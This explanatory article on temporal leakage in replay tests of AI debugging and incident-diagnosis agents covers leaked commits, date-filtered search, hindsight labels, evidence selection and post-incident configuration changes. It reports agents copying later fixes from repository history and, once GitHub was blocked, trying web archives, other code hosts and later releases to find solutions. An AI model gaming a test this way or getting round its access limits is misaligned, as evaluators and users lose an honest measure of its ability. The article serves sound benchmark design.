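Deleting the later commits is the most likely reason for most of GPT-5.4's drop from 102 flagged attempts to 4, though the new folder names may have contributed too. With later commits present, Jiang and colleagues flagged GPT-5.4 more than twelve times as often as GPT-5.3-Codex, another model from the same company. A team that had tested only GPT-5.3-Codex might have attributed its 8 flagged attempts to chance and left the later commits in place.

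A flag does not prove that the agent read the fix. For GPT-5.4, the issue number appeared 1,007 times in tool output and only 16 times in the agent's requests to the tools, so in some attempts it may just have been one entry in a long list. The number turned up in 28.3% of attempts, but the share that copied an answer could be lower. It could also be higher, since an agent can find a fix by searching for its subject, without the number appearing. Jiang and colleagues replaced the flagged attempts and don't give a score for the leaky set-up, so the figures don't show how many points the leak added.

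### Bug reports that already name the code

For 54 of the 120 bugs, the report contains the exact name of a file or function that the annotators marked as faulty. Whether this is a leak depends on when someone wrote the name and on which job the test imitates.

Jiang and colleagues imitate a developer who picks up a bug report. People who file such reports have often investigated the problem first, and 37 of the 120 reports include an analysis of it. Stack traces, which list the functions that were running when the program failed, appear in 28 reports and can name the faulty function before anyone has diagnosed the problem. For this developer, all of this is ordinary evidence, like the support worker's correct guess in the checkout ticket.

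The same report would be leakage for an agent that starts work when the first alert fires. The report's author may have written it hours or days after the first symptom, and has already done part of the agent's job. If someone added the function's name to the description after finding the cause, the name is leakage for the developer too. Only the report's edit history can show whether this happened.

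Reports can also mislead. One ZooKeeper report describes servers that end up with different data after a restart. Most of the report is about how the servers elect a leader, but the main fault is in the code that shuts a server down. Agents often followed the report to the election code, came up with a plausible explanation there and stopped looking.

On average, though, the names help a lot. For bugs without a usable stack trace, GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the blocks when the report named a faulty function and 65.6% when it named no faulty code. GPT-5.4 averaged 66.6% over all 120 bugs but 58.3% over the 66 whose reports contain no exact name. If both averages come from the same runs, it averaged about 77% on the 54 whose reports do contain one.

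Some of that gap may exist because the bugs in the second group are harder in other ways, so it isn't a reliable measure of inflation. Deleting the 54 reports would also make the benchmark less like a developer's real work. It is better to give separate scores, as Jiang and colleagues do for reports that name a function, a file or class, or nothing relevant. The scores for reports that name nothing relevant are the most useful for judging how an agent would do at 14:05, with only an alert to go on.

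### Letting the builder see more than the agent

The people who build a test can use the later history that they hide from the agent, and they need it because the fix is often the best evidence of what was wrong. *SWE-Time* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,661 cases from 65 public repositories, uses the complete history to establish the answers but shows the agent only what was available at the time in question.

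One of their two tasks is close to the checkout problem. The agent reads a report that something has stopped working, gets the history up to a cutoff based on that report, and has to name the commit that broke it. For the reference answer, the builders start with the commit that the developers identified, then run a test on the code just before and just after it to confirm that the fault appears only in the later version. The agent may run old versions of the code and write its own tests, but it never sees the builders' test or the developers' conclusion.

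In the other task, the agent predicts which of the project's automated jobs a requested change would set off. It receives the request and the code as it stood before the change, with no history. The builders work out the answer from the files that the developers eventually changed. If the agent could see that list of files, it would need to do little more than match them against the project's rules.

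Xiao and colleagues enforce the separation by cleaning the text of the reports, running automated checks for later material in each package, and restricting the network while the agent works. A person also reviews every case for indirect hints. A program can easily confirm that no commit is newer than the cutoff, but it may miss a hint such as a report that ends with "this worked again once I undid Tuesday's change".

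A team could treat the checkout incident the same way. The scorer would keep the postmortem, the fix and the complete change log, and the agent would get a package built from the 14:05 versions. The builder should start with an empty folder and add only admissible items, so that overlooking an item leaves it out of the package instead of leaking it. Xiao and colleagues also found that historical code contributes to agents' performance, which is another reason to keep the earlier commits.

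### Web search

Cleaning the local repository isn't enough if the agent can download another copy. After Adams and colleagues cleaned theirs, they saw agents try to download the public project, including its later history, from the code-hosting site GitHub. Blocking GitHub was awkward because other parts of the test needed it to install software, and because it has legitimate uses, such as reading the source code of another program the project relies on. When GitHub was blocked, agents tried web archives, another code host and package registries, which distribute published versions of software.

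Adams and colleagues' examples of agents scraping the web for solutions include one that tried to download what it described as a much older release of the project. But if the release was older than the bug report, a developer could have downloaded it at the time, and comparing a broken version with an older one is a sensible way to find a fault. Downloading a release from after the fix would be leakage. Package registries offer both kinds of release, so allowing access to them is a risk unless the tester also limits the versions. Cursor's strict set-up allows access only to package registries, which Cursor calls a best-effort control.

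Adams and colleagues also tried telling the agent not to use online solutions or copy from other parts of the history. In early tests this reduced the behaviour but didn't end it, so the instruction can't replace blocking access to those sources. It is still worth including because it rules out the explanation that the agent didn't know the rules.

Another option is to let the agent search the web but ask the search engine only for pages from before the cutoff. The best evidence on how well this works comes from tests of forecasting systems on past events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give several reasons not to trust date filters:

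- Site owners edit pages without changing the publication date.
- An old article may appear with new comments, adverts or a sidebar of current stories.
- The search engine may not know when a page first went up.

Ranking is another problem, because the search engine orders old pages using today's software and what is considered important today. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" in pages from before 2020, pages about US politics ranked highly, although the date became strongly linked with politics only after the events of January 2021. A search for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous during the Covid-19 pandemic. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect that later events shaped these rankings, but can't prove it.

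The shop's internal search could have the same fault. Suppose the checkout postmortem links to the March postmortem about the search service, and the shop's search tool favours pages that many other pages link to. In a replay, the March postmortem might come first in the results for "checkout slow". It was available on day 1, but an agent searching then might never have found it.

### How often date filters fail

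In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to measure the problem. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 searches, and the team fetched about 100 pages that Google or DuckDuckGo dated to before the question opened. Another model then graded how much each page revealed about what happened later.

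| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages fetched | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages containing later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly indicated the outcome or stated it | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that stated the outcome | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Many of the leaks were kinds that Paleka and colleagues had described. For a question about North Korean missile launches with a cutoff in November 2021, the filter let through a database first published in 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article that had nothing recent in its text but had a link beside it to news of a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so a second check on the page's own date would also have missed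 it.

El Lahib and colleagues also found that a page can leak an answer by not mentioning an event. One question asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The filter returned a timeline of relations between the two countries up to 2025 that didn't mention a war, so a model could infer that there hadn't been one. The same could happen in the checkout replay if the agent opened the database supplier's current list of past outages. If the list had no entry for day 1, the agent could rule out the supplier more confidently than anyone could have at 14:05.

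Leakage was more common with older cutoffs, probably because page owners had had more time to make updates. Around 46% to 48% of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, compared with about 27% when it was in 2025. A replay of last month's incident should therefore be safer than a replay of one from three years ago, though 27% is still a high rate.

These figures depend on a grading model that agreed exactly with human annotators on 76.1% of a sample of 134 pages, and most of its disagreements were by one step on the scale. The rates per question also depend on fetching about 100 pages for each, so an agent that opens five would come across fewer leaks. World events are discussed all over the web, while a slow checkout page at a private shop may not be mentioned anywhere. A major cloud outage or a bug in popular open-source software falls somewhere in between,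 so the 71% can't be applied directly to incidents.

El Lahib and colleagues also tested how much the leaks helped a forecasting model. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gets 0.25. On 93 yes-or-no questions, the model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that strongly indicated or stated the outcome. It scored 0.244 without any pages, so the clean pages gave it almost no help on these questions. The team had picked questions for which the search had returned at least one page stating the answer. The gap therefore measures how much a leak helps when there is one, and the average effect over all questions would probably be smaller.

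### Adding more filters

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) keeps the date filter in a forecasting system but adds three more defences. Each has a counterpart in an incident replay.

| Layer | In the forecasting system | In the checkout replay |
|---|---|---|
| Date filter | The search engine returns only pages dated before the cutoff | Search returns only documents dated before 14:05 |
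| Content filter | A language model reads each result and removes those with later information | A model removes a page that mentions the rollback |
| Limits on data tools | Tools for share prices and similar data stop at the cutoff | Metric and log queries stop at 14:05 |
| Blocked addresses | The agent can't open pages that may show the question's outcome | The agent can't open the live ticket or the postmortem |

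A date limit on the data tools is not enough because, as Murphy points out, some sources revise past values. A March figure downloaded in June may differ from the one people saw in March. The shop would have this problem if its monitoring system filled gaps in the 14:00 metrics an hour later. A query that stops at 14:05 would then return numbers that nobody could have seen at 14:05.

Murphy used a second model, from a different company, to audit 2,272 search results from half of the test. The model flagged 341 of them as leaks, of which the content filter had removed 320. The other 21 made up about 1.5% of the results that the agent saw, but they were spread across 14 of the 76 questions for which it searched the web, or 18.4%. The 18.4% figure is more useful for deciding whether to trust the score on a particular case.

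The filter also removed 577 results that the auditing model considered clean, almost 30% of all the clean ones. One was a page about typical June weather in the French city of Dijon, which the filter misclassified as a report on a June after the cutoff. The auditing model made mistakes too. It flagged an older article on Ethiopia because the page linked to an update dated three days after the cutoff. Murphy counts this as a false alarm because the article itself contained nothing new. Strictly, the link's title is still leakage, because nobody could have read it before the cutoff, but it is unlikely to have helped the agent.

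Removing a contaminated page can also distort a test. Paleka and colleagues note that the original version of an updated article may have pointed towards the wrong outcome. A forecaster at the time would have read it and perhaps been misled, but if a filter drops the updated page, the tested system sees neither version and avoids that mistake. The same can happen with a runbook. Suppose the old checkout runbook recommended a useless restart and the team corrected it on day 7. If a filter removes the corrected version, the agent won't see the bad advice either. It might then do better than it would have on day 1, even though the filter worked as intended. To avoid this, the builder has to restore the old version.

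El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen collection of pages with reliable timestamps, although they haven't tested how well this works. Even a frozen collection can leak information if a current search engine ranks the saved pages. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking them with a simple word-matching method or an older model, though they accept that the search results may be much worse.

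Teams replaying their own incidents have an easier job than forecasters, who might need any page on the web. The checkout agent would mostly need the database manual for the version in use, the supplier's status page and the shop's own documents. The team could save copies of all three when it saves the telemetry, and let the agent search the copies.

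## Labels and evidence chosen with hindsight

The people who build a test know how the incident ended, so they can shape the test around the answer even if they hide every later record from the agent. They can use that knowledge in four ways, which affect the score differently.

| What the builder decides with later knowledge | In the checkout replay | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| What the true cause was | The reference answer is the cut from 200 connections to 20 | Usually none, but too low if the 14:05 evidence can't support that answer |
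| Whether an earlier action was wise | An agent loses marks for checking the database before it raised the limit | Too low for careful agents, too high for lucky ones |
| Which evidence to save | The snapshot covers only the checkout service and its database | Usually too high |
| Which incidents to include | Only incidents with a confirmed cause get in | Often too high, but it can go either way |

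The agent never sees the reference answer or the grades, so using later knowledge to produce them isn't leakage as defined earlier, even if it makes the score misleading. The agent does see the evidence, so later knowledge can leak through how that evidence was chosen.

### Establishing the true cause

A hindsight label is a reference answer or grade that depends on facts learned after decision time. Testers usually want this for a diagnosis. At 14:05, nobody knew the cause of the checkout incident, so a reference answer based only on the evidence available then would record people's guesses.

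The label can still be unfair if it requires more than the evidence supports. At 14:05 the agent could establish only that the service had run out of connections. If the scorer requires the answer "someone cut the limit to 20", an agent that reports only what it could establish will fail, while one that guesses correctly will pass. To avoid this, the scorer could write down how much of the true cause an agent could establish from the 14:05 evidence, and give full marks for establishing that much.

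People can also disagree about the answer even with hindsight. In the Volvo study, experts accepted 4 of 12 cases by one judgement and 9 by another.

### Grading an action by how it turned out

Later knowledge does more damage when the grade is for an action. Suppose the evidence at 14:05 fits two causes:

- Cause A, with probability 0.6, is that someone cut the connection limit.
- Cause B, with probability 0.4, is that the database has slowed down, so each request holds its connection for longer.

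Raising the limit immediately adds no outage time if A is true. If B is true, it sends more work to a struggling database and extends the outage by 10 minutes. Switching to a standby database immediately adds 10 minutes if A is true and no time if B is true. The agent can also spend 2 minutes checking how fast the database responds, then apply the right fix.

| Action at 14:05 | Cost if A is true | Cost if B is true | Expected cost |
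|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit at once | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Switch databases at once | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Check first | 2 | 2 | 2 |

On the evidence, checking first is clearly the best choice. Then the rollback shows that A was true. A grader who uses this fact ranks the agent that checked first, with a loss of 2, below the one that raised the limit without checking, with a loss of 0. If B had been true, the same grader would have preferred the immediate switch, again by 0 to 2, so checking first never gets the top grade, whatever the cause turns out to be.

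The ranking of agents also depends on how the tester combines the grades. Over 100 incidents like this one, an agent that always raises the limit does better than the careful agent in about 60 and worse in about 40, so a test that counts wins would rank it first. But its mistakes are serious enough that it loses about 400 minutes in total, against 200 for the careful agent. Adding up the lost minutes would therefore correctly rank the careful agent first, even though every loss is measured with hindsight.

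That only works if the incidents contain the two causes in roughly their real proportions. With these figures, raising the limit immediately becomes the better choice on average when A accounts for more than 80% of the cases. A team that happened to collect mostly incidents caused by cut limits would conclude that checking is a waste of time.

### Why graders may not notice

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports three experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of what came before it. GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias* describes one such task, in which five groups of students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. The experimenters told four of the groups how the conflict had ended, giving each a different ending. The students then said how probable they would have thought each of the four outcomes.

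Fischhoff found that people thought an outcome more likely once they had heard that it happened, even if the report was false. Hearing the outcome also changed which facts in the account they considered relevant. They were largely unaware of this, and overestimated what they would have known, and what others had known, without the report. An engineer who grades the 14:05 decision after reading the postmortem could make the same mistake and believe that the cut limit was obvious all along.

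FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the original experiments and two failed ones. The successful one had 890 participants and repeated the experiment on what people think they would have known.

Another experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, did find a gap. Participants' estimates averaged about 61% when they were told to judge in hindsight and about 50% when told to judge in foresight. Those who got the hindsight instructions first lowered their estimates when they were then given the foresight ones. Graders may therefore do better if the tester explicitly asks them to judge from the 14:05 evidence, but using graders who don't know the cause would be safer.

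### Hindsight and belief labels compared

A belief label scores an action by its expected result, given the evidence available when the decision was made. In the checkout example, the belief labels are the expected costs of 4, 6 and 2. *Gather or Act?* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, 2026) used a simulated chemical plant to measure how often belief labels and hindsight labels lead to different verdicts.

In the main scenario, the readings from a group of sensors stop changing. Either the network link has failed or the module that digitises the readings has frozen. The plant behaves the same way in both cases. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes, and replacing the module takes about an hour. After the wrong repair, the plant keeps running on stale readings and may drift into an emergency shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and gives the right answer 97% of the time. The penalty is 100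 points for a shutdown, 2 for a repair and 0.2 for a trace.

The data set has 9,908 decision points from 1,990 simulated faults and disturbances. At each one, the simulator tries between 4 and 35 possible actions from exactly the same state. It runs each action four times, lets a fixed set of rules take over afterwards, and adds up the costs over the next three hours. If *c* is the true cause and *R* the number of runs, the hindsight label for action *a* is the average cost with that cause active:

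*J*ʰ(*a*) = (1/*R*) Σₖ *J*ₖ(*a* | *c*)

For the belief label, the simulator also runs a twin of the incident in which the other cause, *c′*, is active. The twin repeats everything the operator has done so far, written *h*, so the history matches up to the decision. The label weights the two average costs by π, the probability of each cause given the evidence:

*J*ᵇ(*a*) = π(*c*) *J*ʰ(*a*) + π(*c′*) (1/*R*) Σₖ *J*ₖ(*a* | *c′*, *h*)

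In the set with a natural mix of faults, the probability that the cause is a failed link rather than a frozen module starts at about 52%. If a trace then indicates that the link is down, the probability rises to about 97%, and the belief label moves close to the hindsight label for a failed link. If the evidence rules out one cause completely, the two labels are equal.

Mohammadi Ruzbahani also built a stress set with more high-stakes incidents. A backup channel is an easy way to restore the readings if the link has failed, but half of the incidents in this set don't have one. The table covers only ambiguous decisions, which are those from incidents with one of the two look-alike causes.

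| Ambiguous decisions | Gathering evidence is best, by hindsight labels | Gathering evidence is best, by belief labels |
|---|---|---|
| Natural set | 1.6% | 15.5% |
| Stress set, backup available | 1.7% | 12.5% |
| Stress set, no backup | 1.8% | 33.1% |

Hindsight labels almost never rate gathering evidence as the best action, even where it is the right choice a third of the time. In ambiguous decisions, the action with the best hindsight label was a mistake according to the belief labels 29% of the time in the natural set and 34% in the stress set. The gap between the two kinds of label is largest when there is no backup, presumably because the operator has no low-risk action to try while still unsure of the cause.

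### What hindsight labels are still good for

Mohammadi Ruzbahani proves that the two kinds of label have the same average, assuming that the probabilities are correct and that the simulated costs for each cause don't depend on which cause is really active. But the hindsight label's variance is larger by at least *p*(1 − *p*)*d*², where *p* is the probability of one cause and *d* is the difference in an action's average cost between the two causes.

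For raising the checkout limit at once, the variance of the hindsight label is 0.6 × 0.4 × 10² = 24. The label is either 0 or 10 minutes, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of almost 5. A tester comparing this action with checking first would need about 24 such incidents before the expected 2-minute difference was twice its standard error. Many incident benchmarks have more than 24 cases, but few have 24 that depend on the same choice.

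Mohammadi Ruzbahani tested whether the noise matters in practice by training the same kind of decision rule on each set of labels and comparing the rules' regret, which is the cost of the chosen action minus the cost of the best one available. Training on belief labels gave 11% lower regret on the stress set and 27% lower regret on ambiguous decisions without a backup. It gave no clear gain where a backup existed or in the natural set.

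Those comparisons were also scored with belief labels, which might have favoured the rule trained on them. When hindsight labels were used for scoring instead, the reductions were 9% and 21%, and only the second was statistically significant. That rule's advantage is therefore fairly well supported for high-stakes ambiguous decisions but uncertain for other decisions.

Another test used labels that treated the cause favoured by the evidence as certain. Rules trained on these labels had a higher expected cost than rules trained on hindsight labels. An incident team could make this mistake by deciding that A was "the likely cause at the time" and then grading every action as if A were a fact. Moderate errors in the probabilities did no measurable harm overall, so a team can use rough estimates as long as it keeps both causes in the calculation.

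Belief labels also have limitations. In this data set, calling in a human operator is never the best action, because the rules that take over afterwards don't use the operator's report. The results come from a simulated plant where faults are accidental and nobody forges evidence. A team can't rerun a real outage with a different cause, but for the checkout incident it could give the 14:05 evidence to engineers who don't know how the incident ended, ask them for the probability of each cause, and estimate the costs from past incidents.

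Hindsight can also help train an agent. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, trained a small language model on household tasks in a text-based game. When rewarded only for finishing a task, the model succeeded 72.8% of the time. When a second model read each whole attempt afterwards and scored whether each action had helped, success rose to 82.9%. When the second model instead scored whether the task would succeed after each action, success was 69.3%.

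This doesn't contradict the checkout example. Someone training an agent can use the incident's outcome to find out which steps mattered, but someone testing it has to judge its steps by what it could have known at the time. The wording of the question might also help the tester. A tester who asks "did this step help?" could give credit for a check that ruled out a slow database, whereas one who asks "was this the most efficient action?" would give it none.

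### Evidence chosen by someone who knows the answer

Fischhoff's finding about relevance also applies to snapshots. Someone who has read the postmortem knows that the database connections matter and that the delivery service's logs don't. If the shop runs 60 services and the snapshot covers two, an agent that blames one of them at random has an even chance of being right. Every item in the snapshot may have been readable at 14:05, but the choice of items contains information nobody had then.

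Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, calls this briefing-selection leakage. In that experiment, language models play the staff of a company choosing a strategy in nine successive eras, starting in 1990. For each era they receive a briefing containing only earlier facts. One briefing for 1990 highlighted a 1989 proposal for a hypertext system at CERN, the physics laboratory where the World Wide Web began. A company could have known about the proposal in January 1990, but it would have had little reason to pick it out from everything else published that year.

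The example shows that this kind of leak can happen, but not how much it adds to a score. Ghosh ran only four simulations and did not test the effect of selection separately. The models also knew the history from their training. In each run, the model that judged one era's decisions also wrote the next era's briefing. Ghosh sensibly recommends separating the two jobs, but a separate author who knows the outcome can still choose facts that hint at it.

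Datadog had a related problem with real incidents. The agent that helps write its reference answers starts with the true cause, taken from a customer's feedback. Barton explains that the agent also gathers related signals and turns vague feedback such as "it was slow" into a precise statement. People used to do most of this by hand. With the agent's help, validation time per case fell by more than 95% in a week, and people now mainly review cases with low confidence scores.

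Using the agent this way to establish the cause is reasonable, and Datadog compared its output with human judgement. But a reference answer drafted by an agent may resemble the explanations the same agent gives when tested, which could give that agent an advantage over a competitor that describes the same fault differently. Barton gives no comparison that would show whether this happens.

The evidence was a bigger problem because early snapshots preserved mainly the signals connected to the known cause. Barton compares this to an "open-book exam with only the relevant pages". The team then added components that shared a platform, team or monitor with those in the causal chain, or had similar names. The pass rate fell by roughly 11% and the number of cases by 35%.

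Since the set of cases changed too, the fall in the pass rate doesn't measure the effect of the narrow snapshots. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent passed 70 of the 100 original cases with broad snapshots, then 40 of the remaining 65 with narrow ones, a drop from 70% to about 62%. If 30 of the original passes were among the 35 discarded cases, the agent passed 40 of the other 65 both times, and the snapshots made no difference to the pass rate. If the discarded cases were unusually hard, the snapshots made more difference than the drop suggests. To measure the effect, the team would have to run the same agent on narrow and broad snapshots of the same cases, and Barton reports no such test.

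Barton writes that the broader snapshots made the results predictive of how the agent behaves in production. These snapshots are surely more realistic, but the team still chose the extra components by starting from the cause and working outwards. In the checkout replay, a snapshot made this way would be full of components close to the database connections, and an agent might learn to look for whatever those components have in common.

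A replay can also reveal the builder's choices if it returns an error for every query whose results nobody saved. An agent that gets errors for the delivery service and answers for the database can guess that the database matters. It is better to set a rule for what to save before anyone knows the cause, such as saving the same telemetry for every service that checkout calls, directly or through one other service. A versioned replay, which also restores old settings, needs a rule like this for the settings too.

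A builder who knows the answer can also make a snapshot too hard. If they know that the database was healthy, they may not save its response times. An agent then can't rule out a slow database, and it loses marks whether it stops there or guesses.

### Which incidents get into the test

Most replays need a confirmed cause, so they leave out incidents that nobody ever explained. Those incidents are probably harder than average, so a score on the rest will overstate the agent's performance on all the incidents it would face at work. Keeping only cases that someone could diagnose from the saved evidence, as the DistDebug-Bench team did, is fair to the agent, but it also limits the score to solvable cases.

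False alarms are also easy to leave out. If every case has a real fault, the test never penalizes an agent that always blames something. In Mohammadi Ruzbahani's natural set, waiting was at least as good as any other action in 66.5% of decisions, even by hindsight labels. A test made only of dramatic outages would do little to reward an agent for knowing when to leave a system alone.

Selection can also lower a score. Datadog looks for cases that its agent fails, partly by searching customers' negative feedback, and creates cases for abilities the agent doesn't have yet. This is a good way to find weaknesses and compare versions, but the resulting pass rate doesn't estimate how often the agent succeeds for customers. The rate could also fall from one month to the next just because the team found harder cases.

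Mohammadi Ruzbahani handles selection well by never combining the natural and stress sets. The gain from belief labels is clear only in the stress set, so an average over both would depend on how many stress incidents the builder chose to include. A team with fewer incidents could use every incident from a fixed period and score the difficult ones separately.

### Labels as people knew them at the time

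Researchers who predict software vulnerabilities faced the problem of label timing well before anyone tested incident agents. Their models learn from old files marked as vulnerable or not, then predict which files in a new release contain security flaws. Many studies marked a file as vulnerable from the day the flaw entered the code, even though nobody discovered it until much later, so their models learned from flaws that no developer could have known about at the time.

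*The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities* (Jimenez, Rwemalika and colleagues, 2019) compared this practice with training only on vulnerabilities that people had already found. *An Empirical Study on the Performance of Vulnerability Prediction Models* (Sellitto, Sheykina and colleagues) summarises the results using a correlation measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With realistic labels, the averages for models that had looked promising fell to 0.08 for the Linux kernel and 0.10 for the network tool Wireshark, both close to chance, and to 0.22 for the encryption library OpenSSL.

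The same error can affect an agent that learns from past incidents. Suppose the shop blamed a May outage on the network, then discovered in August that the cause was a full disk. An agent tested on the June checkout incident should learn the network explanation, because an agent deployed in June would have learned it too.

The scorer, by contrast, should use the corrected label. In their own study of two web applications, Sellitto and colleagues used only vulnerabilities published before each release, both to train the models and to label the test files. This is realistic for training, but in scoring it counts a correct warning as a false alarm if the file's flaw is discovered a year later. The models did badly in this setting, sometimes worse than chance, and it is unclear how much of that was due to the test labels.

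### Labels settled too early

Fixing the grade as soon as the agent stops avoids hindsight but can miss a later failure. Suppose an agent restarts the checkout service at 14:10 and the page speeds up. A scorer who checks at 14:12 records a success, but by 14:20 the service has run out of connections again because the limit is still 20.

Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, use the term "outcome finality" for the condition that no later event can change the result a test reports. They showed what can happen without it by replaying a recorded agent action that asks a service to save a value. The service acknowledges the request at once but may save the value up to a quarter of a second later. They scored each trial both at the acknowledgement and after the operation had finished. The two labels matched in all 50 trials without a delay and differed in all 150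 trials with one.

They built the delays into the test, so those counts don't measure how often the error happens elsewhere. They also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks. Six let agents start work that could continue after the run, but their documentation didn't cover what happens to that work before scoring. Those benchmarks may have safeguards that aren't publicly documented.

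Under Casheekar and Tangirala's rule, a tester may record a final success or failure only after dealing with every effect that could still change that label. The tester can block the effect, follow it until it finishes, or show that every possible result leads to the same label. For example, if the checkout agent only wrote a diagnosis and changed nothing, no later recovery could count as its repair. Until the tester has dealt with every remaining effect in one of these ways, the label should be "unresolved".

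The cause may also take time to establish. An engineer identified the lowered limit as the cause at 14:40, but the team could still have found during the postmortem that a script had lowered it and would do so again the next night. The scorer can wait until day 7 to settle the reference answer, as long as the agent sees only evidence that was available by 14:05. The scorer can assign a belief label for the agent's first action sooner, because that label depends on what the evidence supported at the time.

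## Systems and agents configured after the incident

Even if a team freezes the evidence at 14:05, hides the postmortem and settles the reference answer fairly, the replay can still leak information if it uses today's alert rules and agent, because both may have changed as a result of the checkout incident. This problem has no standard name or definition. "Stabilised configuration" is a workable term for a version of the investigated system, or of the agent and its knowledge, that a team settled on after the incident and that reflects lessons from it.

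To judge whether a later change leaks information about the incident, it helps to ask whether the team would have made it if the incident had never happened. A routine operating system update installed on day 3 is fine because it contains no lesson from the checkout incident. A new language model is usually fine too, since teams use replay partly to find out how a new model handles old problems.

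### The system under investigation

The shop might make several changes after the incident, and they don't all push the score in the same direction.

| Change after the incident | What the agent finds in the replay | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| A new alert for exhausted connections | An alert that points to the cause | Easier |
| A dashboard renamed "Checkout database connections" | A hint about where to look | Easier |
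| A service map that now shows the connection pool | A suspect that was missing from the old map | Easier |
| The connection limit restored to 200 | A setting with nothing wrong | Harder |
| A new build that rejects limits below 100 | A checkout page that works | Impossible |

The new alert is easy to overlook. Suppose the team titled it "Checkout: database connections exhausted" and wrote in its description that the responder should look for a lowered limit. If the replay applies today's alert rules to the saved metrics, the rule fires on the numbers from day 1, and at 14:05 the agent finds the alert next to the latency alert. Checking the data's timestamps doesn't reveal the leak, because the shop was already recording every number the rule needs. Even if the team has removed the ticket comment, the fix commit and the postmortem, the agent can still read the cause in the alert.

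An alert combines data with a rule, and a combined record is admissible only if all its parts were available in time. The data were available by 14:05, but the rule wasn't available until day 2, so the alert isn't admissible. It would be inadmissible even if the shop had planned the rule for months.

A corrected setting has the opposite effect and hides the cause. If the agent looks up the connection limit and the replay returns today's value, it sees 200, while the saved logs show requests waiting with only 20 connections in use. An agent that reasons carefully could rule out a lowered limit, which was the actual cause, and lose marks. The problem is worse if the team tests on a running copy of the shop built from current code, because nothing fails and the agent has nothing to diagnose. The tester can set the limit back to 20 by hand, but then the new alert also fires, and the patched build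 rejects the value. These faults make the score unreliable, although they aren't leakage.

To avoid both problems, the builder has to restore the settings, rules and names along with the telemetry. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (2026) gives an example using ordinary work records. A payments service starts to fail at 18:42, and at 19:05 the engineer in charge asks an agent for the timeline and asks whether a fix is under way. The engineer has just noted a link to a recent configuration change, but nobody opens a fix until 20:10. The builder reconstructs the incident record as it stood at 19:05, with three entries and no root cause, and the right answer about the fix is "not yet". A team could keep its alert rules and service map in the same way, with a start and end time for each version.

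Old systems can also stop working for reasons unrelated to any incident. Terminal-Bench is a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line. Its maintainers had to repair 28 of the tasks for version 2.1, partly because outside software that the tasks relied on had changed (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*). If a team saves only its own code, the old checkout service may no longer start a year later.

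### The agent

The agent's prompts, tools, procedures and memory can also contain lessons from the incident. Suppose the team reads the agent's transcript on day 7, sees that the agent never looked at the connection limit, and adds a line to its prompt: "when a page is slow, compare the connection limit with last week's value". This is a sensible change for production. But if the agent then passes a rerun of the checkout replay, the team learns mainly that the agent follows its prompt, and little about how it would handle a fault that nobody had prepared it for.

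Other examples are less obvious. The team might notice that the connection limit fell by 90% and have the agent flag any setting that changes by more than 80%. Or it might write a tool that lists each service's connection limits. Neither mentions the checkout incident, so searching the agent's files for the incident's name would miss both.

The judge, the model that grades the answers, can change too. If the team rewrites the judge's instructions after reading the agent's answers, the agent's score can rise without any change to the agent. This isn't leakage either, but scores from the old and new judges aren't comparable.

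### Versions in Diviner

Diviner, Meta's diagnostic agent, has the most fully described method for handling these versions. Ghosh and colleagues keep its diagnostic knowledge outside the model, in files that people can read and replace. A "skill" is a procedure for one check. A "workflow" arranges skills into a strategy for one class of incident, including which checks come first and which results rule out a line of inquiry. A registry stores the owner and version of each skill and workflow, and the record of every investigation includes the versions used.

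Diviner's knowledge of past incidents also has versions. An automated process condenses each reviewed incident into a short description of its context, symptoms, cause and mitigation, and indexes these four parts separately, so the agent can search for incidents with similar symptoms without knowing the cause. Meta publishes this collection as a series of snapshots, each with a cutoff, and each investigation uses one snapshot throughout. When the team tests Diviner on a past incident, it uses a snapshot from before that incident and excludes later revisions of the incident's record. In the checkout example, an agent tested this way could look up the March outage of the search service but not the checkout incident itself. Diviner may use past incidents only as a source of ideas, and has to support its conclusion with evidence from the one it is investigating.

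Ghosh and colleagues list what a valid replay has to restore. The examples in this table apply their list to the checkout incident.

| What the replay restores | What a later version could add at 14:05 |
|---|---|
| Original alert input | The day-2 alert for exhausted connections |
| Saved tool responses | Metrics from after the rollback |
| Skills and workflows | A step that checks the connection limit |
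| Knowledge of past incidents | The checkout incident and its cause |
| Registry | A new tool for reading connection limits |
| Configuration | A limit of 200 |
| Model | Training on the shop's published postmortem |
| Judge | A different standard for a correct answer |

They also withhold the postmortem and any field with a reviewed root cause. Few teams will have all of this for an incident from last year, and some items, such as a model its developer has withdrawn, may be impossible to restore.

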